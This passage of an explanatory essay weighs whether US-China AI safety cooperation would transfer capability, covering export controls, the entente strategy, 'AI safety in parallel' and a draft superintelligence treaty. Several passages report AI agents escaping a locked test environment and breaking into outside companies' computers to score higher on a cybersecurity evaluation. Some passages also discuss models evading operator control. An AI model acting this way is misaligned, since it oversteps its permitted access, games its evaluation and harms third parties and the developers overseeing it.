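# Democratic and authoritarian rivals in AI: does safety cooperation transfer technology?

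## The rivalry, the agreements in question and the basic terms

The United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments say they want to talk about its dangers. These include AI-run cyberattacks, help for people who want to make biological or chemical weapons, weapons that fire without a human decision, and systems that escape their developers' control. Safety cooperation between rivals is any joint effort to reduce such dangers by competing states that do not trust each other. People who work together to make a technology safe may also teach each other how to make it more powerful. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how large this risk is and whether the gain in safety is worth it.

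In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms the dialogue and the channel but adds no detail on either point. Those details will greatly affect how much technology the channel transfers. If an American company found one of its models breaking into outside computers during a test, Chinese engineers would learn little from the bare fact, but an account of how the model got out, which test caught it and how the company retrained it would give them something they could use in their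 own work.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) starts from some people's concern that cooperating with a rival on AI brings unacceptable risks to national security. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) supports the case for talks with a July 2026 remark by Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going", including its successes, failures and vulnerabilities. Her argument also gives the concern some support, because Chinese officials in the same talks can learn the same things about American work.

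### Who competes

Companies build most AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Their governments fund research, buy the products and control exports. American allies and partners hold important parts of the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates contribute money, energy and land for data centres that run on American-designed chips.

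In late 2026 Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes how the two industries follow different plans. American companies try to build the most capable systems, using the newest chips and ever more data centres, and keep most of their leading designs secret. Chinese companies aim for wide global adoption with cheaper models that anyone can download, and some American companies now use these models.

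Concern about AI's dangers rose in both countries after April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with cyberattack abilities that no earlier model had, according to Chow. In November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

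### What goes into frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To make one, a developer runs a training program on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The program feeds the model text, images and other data, compares the model's predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each comparison. The developer then trains the model on worked examples and graded attempts at tasks until it can hold a conversation, write software or plan a piece of work. The developer needs five things for this, and each can reach a rival by a different route.

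**Chips** supply compute, the processing power for training and running a model. They are physical goods that cross borders by sale or smuggling, so customs officers can in principle stop them. But a company can also rent chips in another country's data centre, in which case only instructions and results cross the border.

**Data** comes largely from the public internet, where anyone can collect it. Developers also buy or commission material and use text generated by other models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a second so that the first gains some of the second's abilities. A company may need only ordinary customer accounts to do this.

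**Algorithms** are the methods for building and training a model. Researchers spread them through papers and published code. In 2015, for instance, a team at Microsoft's Beijing research lab introduced deep residual networks, a design in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of starting afresh. This made it possible to train much deeper models, and developers everywhere adopted it.

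**Engineers' know-how** covers what the papers leave out, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together when some fail every day, how to tell early that a training run is going wrong, and which data to throw away. It spreads when people change employers or work side by side for a long time.

**Model weights** are the numbers produced by training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the file, and developers of open-weight models publish theirs for anyone to download. The weights alone do not show how to train a better successor, which still requires the other four ingredients.

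Officials who meet to discuss AI dangers don't exchange chips or model weights, but they can share knowledge of algorithms and test results. If engineers join in and stay long enough, they can also share practical knowledge of how the work is done. This knowledge can pass between countries even when chip sales are banned, and chips and weights can still be smuggled or stolen however careful people are in safety talks.

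### The vocabulary of the dispute

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties agree on goals and pursue them separately. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union endorsed shared aims for AI without setting up any joint work. In collaboration, the parties work together, as when the American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks) ran a joint testing exercise. The distinction matters here because coordination can go ahead with very little contact between the two sides' engineers.

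Technology transfer is the passing of usable knowledge, equipment or access from one state to another, intentionally or not. American companies that wanted to sell in China often set up joint ventures there with local partners, and these ventures considerably helped China's technology industry, most visibly in semiconductors. A leak is a transfer that the giving side did not intend. For example, an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also notice what security systems it uses.

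Something is dual-use if it serves both a safety or civilian purpose and a military or capability-building one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers use this method to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the models much more useful to ordinary customers.

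Tacit knowledge is know-how that documents do not convey. It can spread when people move between organizations. For example, Kai-Fu Lee was the first head of Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory that developed residual networks. He later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI and brought his experience of running a leading laboratory to it.

Bucknall and colleagues describe three harms that cooperation could do besides helping a rival advance in AI. Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, which a state may not want even if its rival gains no special advantage. It could also expose secrets outside AI. For example, studying how well AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Finally, a partner acting in bad faith could plant a backdoor in software that the two sides build together, or misuse computers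 lent for the project.

### A ladder of agreements

"Cooperation with China" can mean anything from a paragraph in a communiqué to a jointly run computing centre. The table orders the main kinds of agreement by how much the parties have to share.

| Agreement | What the parties share | What a rival could learn or gain besides |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | A form of words | Almost nothing |
| Incident hotline | Notice that something went wrong, with some account of it | Signs of what the other side's systems can do and where they fail |
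| Common standards | Views on what developers should do and report | Little where the standards record known practice, more where they describe security in detail |
| Shared test methods | Test questions, software and scoring, perhaps results | What the other side considers dangerous and how it measures it |
| Joint research | Ideas, code and researchers' time | Dual-use methods and tacit knowledge |
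| Inspection of data centres | Access to buildings, chips or records of their use | Hardware details, layout and security systems |
| Shared computing | Use of the chips themselves | Compute for other purposes, and a chance to tamper |

The American and Chinese governments have so far stayed near the bottom. Their November 2024 agreement that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons needed no exchange of technical information. The 2026 incident channel belongs one step higher. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 other US senators want to go further. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they ask for a formal agreement with China on standards for developing, testing and using frontier models.

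Shared testing has mostly remained among friendly governments. The international network of AI safety institutes, for example, ran a trial exercise with a British and a Singaporean testing platform. Universities, by contrast, do joint research without waiting for a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has kept that place, although American researchers write most of their safety papers without any foreign co-author. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the governments of the two countries find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share more AI research.

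Proposals for rivals to inspect each other's AI data centres have not been put into practice. Advocates cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, an arms control agreement that let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory but limited what they could see to an agreed sensor resolution. A United Nations advisory body has called for wider access to shared computing, but nobody has set up such a scheme between rivals at the frontier of AI.

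The order of the steps is only a rough guide to risk. Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification (how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement) to be easier for rivals to cooperate on than joint model testing, even though inspection is a higher step. Two teams can design a method for measuring how much compute a data centre used without revealing anything about their own models. A joint test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require both teams to discuss what such a weapon needs, which each government has good reason to keep secret.

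### Limits of the label "democracies against authoritarian states"

Politicians and company heads often describe the contest as one between democracies and autocracies. This description is partly accurate but misleading in several ways. China is a one-party state, and its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services.

Most of the knowledge in question belongs to private companies, whose interests only partly follow national lines. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and call the American lead a matter of national security. The lead is the distance between one side's best AI and the other's. Both companies have also called for cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took both positions in a single essay in September 2026, ABC News reports. He argued that the United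 States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions, but that slowing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China". President Trump has resisted stronger regulation at home, arguing that it would help China overtake the United States. An American promise to restrain AI would therefore bind companies that the government has been reluctant to regulate.

The alliances do not follow regime type either. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are autocratic monarchies, and the United States treats them as partners in building data centres. An objection to sharing technology with China only because it is not a democracy would apply to the Gulf states too. American officials also weigh whether a state is a military competitor and whether it might pass the technology on.

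Finally, "untrustworthy" describes how each side sees the other. American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American AI systems. Chinese officials accuse the United States of seeking a monopoly, and the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that the safety talks could turn into another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Some Americans fear instead that the talks will give too much away, and an agreement has to hold up despite both fears.

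### Where the views part

Few people in this debate argue that the two governments should simply trust each other, and the disagreement is over more specific claims. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues for safety work that would not require the United States to trust China, share frontier models with it or slow down. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also restrained.

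The fear that safety cooperation will transfer technology rests on four assumptions. The first two are that safety work contains knowledge that also makes AI more capable, and that this knowledge would reach the rival, as critics say it did under some earlier agreements with rivals. The third is that the rival does not already have it from published papers, open-weight models, distillation or theft. The fourth is that losing part of the lead matters. Some hold that a long lead gives the leader time to be careful, so losing it makes everyone less safe. Others think the effort to keep a lead pushes both sides to cut corners. Anyone who rejects even one of these assumptions has much less reason to fear the talks.

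The case for cooperation is weaker if authoritarian governments keep their agreements much less reliably than democratic ones, or if inspectors cannot check a promise about AI without learning the secrets behind it. Export controls complicate both positions. Defenders say they preserve the lead and give Washington something to bargain with, while critics say China has little reason to cooperate on safety with a government that is trying to hold back Chinese industry.

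## The case for keeping a democratic lead and sharing little

Many American officials and several heads of AI companies believe that democracies should build the most capable AI first, keep the means of building it from China, and negotiate about its dangers from a position of strength. Most of them accept a hotline or a joint statement but object to anything that would narrow the gap. Their argument runs like this:

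1. Advanced AI will give decisive military and economic power to whoever has it first.
2. An authoritarian state would use that power to repress its own people and coerce others.
3. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months can turn into a very large advantage.
4. Close cooperation with the rival shortens the lead.
5. Democracies cannot rely on the rival's promises to make up for the loss.
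6. Democracies should therefore stay ahead, share little and bargain from strength.

The argument's premises are claims of fact or forecasts, so evidence can count for or against them. The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that keeping authoritarian states from leading is worth some extra risk from haste.

### What the steps rest on

The best-known argument that a lead in AI could be decisive militarily comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition some 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology destroyed Iraq's large army and lost very few of its own soldiers. He argued that AI able to do the work of scientists and engineers might squeeze decades of military progress into a few years.

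Nobody can test this forecast yet, and critics doubt that a more capable model would by itself make an army stronger. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) points out that a country needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units before it has AI-driven drones, and that China may lead in robotics while the United States leads in software. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* similarly criticises the assumption that new abilities will spread through an army or an economy almost at once. This objection has less force for cyberattacks, because software needs no factory. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, Reuters reported. A defender with the better model can find and fix a weakness before an attacker with a worse one finds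 it, provided the fix reaches everyone who runs the software.

Part of the claim about repression is already documented. The Chinese government watches its citizens on a very large scale and censors what they read. It is harder to know how it would treat other countries if it had much stronger AI. Not everyone who holds this view assumes that democracies would behave well. In January 2026 Amodei argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

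How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves. If AI made frontier research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would contain five years of progress at the old rate. ChinAI mocks the short timelines behind this argument, saying that transformative AI has supposedly been two years away since 2017. Events in 2026 have weakened that criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. Faster research does not necessarily widen the lead, because the follower may also speed up.

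Cooperation could shorten the lead if engineers passed on useful knowledge, or if the more careful side slowed down while the other did not. Amodei worries mostly about slowing down, and he does not treat safety research as a secret. Anthropic's strategy depends on other companies adopting the safety methods it publishes, which Chinese companies can also read. He would therefore have little reason to keep safety knowledge from China unless it also makes models more capable.

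Aschenbrenner argued that an agreement to hold back on AI would be harder to trust than Cold War arms treaties. Those treaties could survive some cheating, because a state that secretly built a few hundred extra warheads still faced thousands on the other side. But if AI progress can suddenly accelerate, a state that breaks an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months, before anyone could respond. Democracies and autocracies alike would know this and have a motive to cheat first. The argument is stronger the faster a cheat could pull ahead and the longer inspectors would take to notice.

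### The entente and its relatives

Aschenbrenner thought a healthy lead would let the United States slow down and spend some months on safety at the most dangerous point, which it could not do with a rival close behind. He called for a government project with very strict security because he thought the labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could take them. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China a deal that shared the peaceful benefits in return for limits on weapons.

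In October 2024 Amodei proposed something similar in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and called it an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly and deny or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use the resulting advantage, even if temporary, to become militarily superior. At the same time it would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology.

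The entente thus includes extensive technology transfer, but only after the democracies have secured their position. A joint research programme set up while the two sides are close in capability would transfer technology first, giving up the leverage meant to persuade the rival to agree to terms.

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They agreed that advanced AI could give one state power over all others. They concluded that a state that openly sought this power would provoke its rivals into sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps ending in strikes on data centres. Each great power would therefore hold back because it expected the others to sabotage its attempt. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI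 Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They still wanted the United States to compete. Their plan included making more chips at home and keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. Unlike the entente, the plan aims to keep the United States strong without trying to win outright. It also gives rivals a common interest in keeping dangerous AI from third parties, which leaves more room for cooperation than Aschenbrenner did.

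### Amodei's position from 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Some people took this as proof that chip controls had failed. Amodei, quoted in ChinaTalk, wrote that such releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He reasoned that better methods make each chip more useful, so a company that has them would do far more with a million chips than with a few thousand.

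Anthropic then made chips the centre of its policy on China. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on its behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. He added that in September 2025 the company had barred customers in China and companies anywhere that were majority-owned by Chinese entities. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (reported in Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). In a May 2026 policy paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies already had a substantial lead in compute and that their main task was to avoid squandering it.

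Amodei's September 2026 essay also called for a slowdown. He had changed his mind after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers during a test, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He proposed that labs host outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that coordination with authoritarian governments then be sought "to the extent this is possible". He wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

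Bauschard reports that Amodei argues companies in democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects would take the lead, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and might gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wanted Washington to keep its chip restrictions, block sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

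Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still held both parts of this position in November. He rejected a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he asked the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. He also applauded the new incident hotline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to the worry that slowing down would let China win: the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei backs three bills for that purpose. The Chip Security bill would require makers to build location checks into exported chips, AI Overwatch would give Congress a say over chip sales, and Match would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment.

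The change since 2024 is therefore smaller than the essays' titles suggest. The entente was a plan to scale up quickly and gain an advantage. By late 2026 Amodei wanted to use part of that advantage for safety, but he still wanted democracies to keep their lead and still relied on chip controls to protect it.

### Whether to spend the lead

How much the United States can slow its AI research without falling behind depends on the size of its lead, and people who want to keep that lead measure it differently. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's research lead of a few months matters less than its compute, which is about nine times China's. Suppose China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount. If China's total is one unit, the United States would have eight and a half units left to run AI for its economy and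 armed forces, and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. On this account, the United States could slow its research considerably without becoming the weaker power.

The calculation treats American compute as one pool, although competing companies own it, and assumes that export controls keep working. Parrack adds that the research lead is practically an illusion if China can steal model weights or copy methods through distillation. Frontier labs are not on course to withstand attacks by a determined state, so he counts time to improve their security as a benefit of a slower pace.

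Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the short research lead. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, which a lead of months cannot provide, so the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause first, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious. He would resume development only if negotiations failed, and then go as slowly as possible without losing to China. He shares Amodei's fear of a Chinese victory but thinks the plan to stay ahead and slow down at home does not provide enough safety.

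Other American leaders see little room for any slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they create, but insisted that the United States stay ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump against Amodei's plan.

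David Sacks, who was the White House's lead AI official until March 2026 and still advises the president, objected to the terms of the plan. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he refused them both an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and any government approval process that would replace product liability. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), when Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called it regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors.

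Amodei replies that rivals who agree to slow down may break competition law, which is why he asked for government support. A voluntary promise would also not cover any company that preferred to overtake the others. He wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they obey a new safety law, but he does not think liability is enough without regulation. Sacks has a point about incumbents, because a large company can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than a new one, but Congress could solve much of that problem by exempting small developers.

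### Whether "China" is an excuse

If the two leading companies could choose to slow down, as Sacks says, perhaps China isn't the reason they hurry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the race as technology companies competing for market share and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei's September essay appeared. Chinese critics add that the company has a commercial interest in controls on its Chinese competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

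Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he asks for laws that would bind his own company too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on 30 November 2026. Defenders can also say that China may be a dangerous rival even if American companies profit from saying so.

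The sacrifices the companies have made so far are a better test than their statements. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, and has delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, and that the delayed training run puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay full automation by about two months. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but the delays are small compared with a lead of some months.

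By Amodei's rule, American companies could slow down by roughly the length of that lead before China overtook them, and they have used very little of it. A single company can't slow down much more on its own, because its American competitors would pass it long before a Chinese one did. Karpf is therefore right that competition among American companies sets the pace for now. Fear of China cannot justify refusing a modest limit that applies to all of them, though this does not refute the argument for keeping a lead.

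### Whether the strategy causes the race

A government that hears its rival plan for military superiority is likely to prepare for the worst. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Chinese experts quoted by Qi saw the American dispute over slowing down as a choice between two ways of containing China. If officials in Beijing agree, they will see an American offer to cooperate on safety as part of that containment.

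Bauschard goes further, citing a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to AI that could match people at most tasks, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built their plan around the same fear.

China may also not be running the race that Americans describe. A guest on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* argues that American companies are betting on an almost all-powerful machine, while China tries to keep pace on models and competes in several other areas. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that both countries are locked into the struggle by the belief that whoever builds such a machine first wins. If China did not intend to race for superintelligence, loud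 American plans to build it first could persuade it to start.

Those who want to keep the lead answer that the competition began before their strategy did. In 2017, five years before the United States imposed its broad controls on advanced chips, China's government announced that it aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. They can also point out that the two governments reached agreements in 2026 while the controls stayed in force. Beijing denounced Amodei's essay in mid-September, but the governments announced their dialogue and incident channel later that month, and in November the presidents agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

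This evidence shows that pressure and limited talks can coexist. It is much weaker support for the claim that pressure makes China negotiate, since the agreements required little of either side and nobody knows what Beijing would have accepted without the controls. It is clearer that the controls have given China a stronger reason to do without American suppliers. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence because they were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Some American officials would rather sell China older chips to keep it dependent. Whether China's effort to replace American chips makes it a more dangerous rival depends on whether its own chips are ready before the period when the lead matters most.

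Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that companies are closer to building AI that outthinks people than to controlling it, so the country that wins the race loses control along with everyone else. This objection would hold even if China never reacted. Aschenbrenner and Amodei answer that this is why the careful side needs extra time. Their reply works only if the leader pauses to use that time and it is long enough to work out how to control the AI.

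## The case for cooperating with a rival on AI safety

Even the country that leads the world in AI can be harmed by a system that another country built badly. People who want the United States and China to cooperate on safety start from this argument, but they disagree about how far cooperation should go. Some want technical talks that leave the competition as it is, while others want a treaty that stops both countries from building more powerful systems. China's government wants to combine safety work with much wider sharing of the technology, partly through a new international body in Shanghai.

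### Talks while the competition continues

OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Xiao, of Tsinghua University, adds in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them. The agents could have entered computers in China just as easily. Xiao worries that a government under attack from a foreign AI system would have little time to find out whether the attack was deliberate, and might retaliate if it guessed wrong. She proposes that agencies in the United States and China name emergency contacts.

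The two governments also share an interest in preventing misuse by third parties. A criminal group can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so better safeguards in either China or the United States protect people in both countries.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, bases a policy called "AI safety in parallel" on these interests. Each government would reduce the risks from its own AI systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Binding agreements would help but would not be necessary. Specialists from both countries would warn each other of new threats and compare ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading an operator's control.

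Sheehan accepts that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. He would share techniques that help safety much more than capability. If a technique makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. If a technical exchange looks too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

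The percentages are only an illustration, since nobody has a unit of safety that officials could use in such a calculation. The rule also ignores who already has the technique. If American engineers share something they already use, only Chinese models improve and the American lead shrinks by the full 2 percent, whereas if the two sides develop it together, both gain and the lead stays about the same. Even so, Sheehan's comparison is more useful than a rule against sharing anything that helps capability, which would exclude a great deal of safety work. The United States could also gain knowledge from China. Sheehan expects some future advances in testing to come from there, and he thinks American officials could learn from how China registers and tests models, though he would not copy its controls on speech.

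Talks also give each side information about the other. Without any, Sheehan argues, leaders on each side will assume that the other is ignoring safety in order to win, and will rush in response. Over several meetings, American officials can judge for themselves whether Chinese colleagues who say that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously" have thought hard about it, which helps them predict what China will do. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" and warned that without it Americans could not learn how to exploit China's vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read that remark have a reason to say less, and the more one side treats safety talks as intelligence work, the less it is likely to learn about safety from them.

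Scientists have gone further than officials. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together leading researchers from China and the West. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At their first meeting they called AI safety "a global public good" and asked for advances in it to be "shared widely", according to Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or make it much easier to design weapons of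 mass destruction. Hinton argued in 2025 that rivals could agree on this much because all countries want to prevent "AI from replacing humans", even though their interests diverge in many other ways (quoted in Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*).

### Whether talks change what laboratories do

There is little sign so far that talks between the United States and China have changed how companies build AI. The governments held an official AI dialogue in May 2024, then none for more than two years. The scientists drew their red lines in 2024, and AI development has sped up since. Agreement is hard even between two American companies. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

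Officials in safety talks may also be unable to carry out what they discuss. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities know the most about frontier AI but governments make the policy. The gap is wider in the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release but rules out compulsory licensing. American officials have since used export controls to decide who may use some models. This gives them more power over companies than the order suggests, but they have not used that power to set safety methods. Chinese regulators, who already require companies to register and test their models, could put an agreed practice into effect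 more easily.

The best evidence that shared work has some effect comes from Chinese law. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion among policy specialists who spoke on condition of anonymity. Participants said that Chinese AI law now contains the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international AI safety reports, which a large group of experts writes under Bengio's leadership. They also said that the categories guide Chinese work on tracking these risks. A shared scientific account can therefore reach Chinese regulators without a treaty, though it may not change how companies train models. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of AI that matches people at most tasks.

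Supporters of limited talks can reply that some benefits, such as having an emergency contact, do not depend on laboratories changing what they build. An emergency contact would also add little work for companies that already have to report accidents. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese rules demand rapid reports of serious incidents.

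*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) suggests using access to the American market to enforce safety standards. A neutral technical body would write tests for three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Auditors would apply the tests to every model before release. Cloud companies and websites that distribute models in the United States would then have to check that foreign open-weight models had passed. Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, so their makers could lose American users. The requirement would therefore put pressure on Chinese laboratories even without a commitment from Beijing. It would have less effect on copies that people had already downloaded and on developers with no interest in the American market.

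### A treaty to stop the frontier

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that better testing in two competing countries is not nearly enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that one built anywhere would threaten everybody. In their view, a country that stopped alone would achieve little. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

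They have therefore drafted a full treaty, under which the United States and China would found a coalition and invite every other state to join. States that stayed out could expect members to refuse them AI chips and chipmaking machines. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but whose status China disputes, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. At first its only members would be the two founding countries, and it could make new decisions only by consensus. Under it, a technical body would track chips, approve training runs and propose rule changes, and either country could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten the limits for thirty days without asking the council.

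The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
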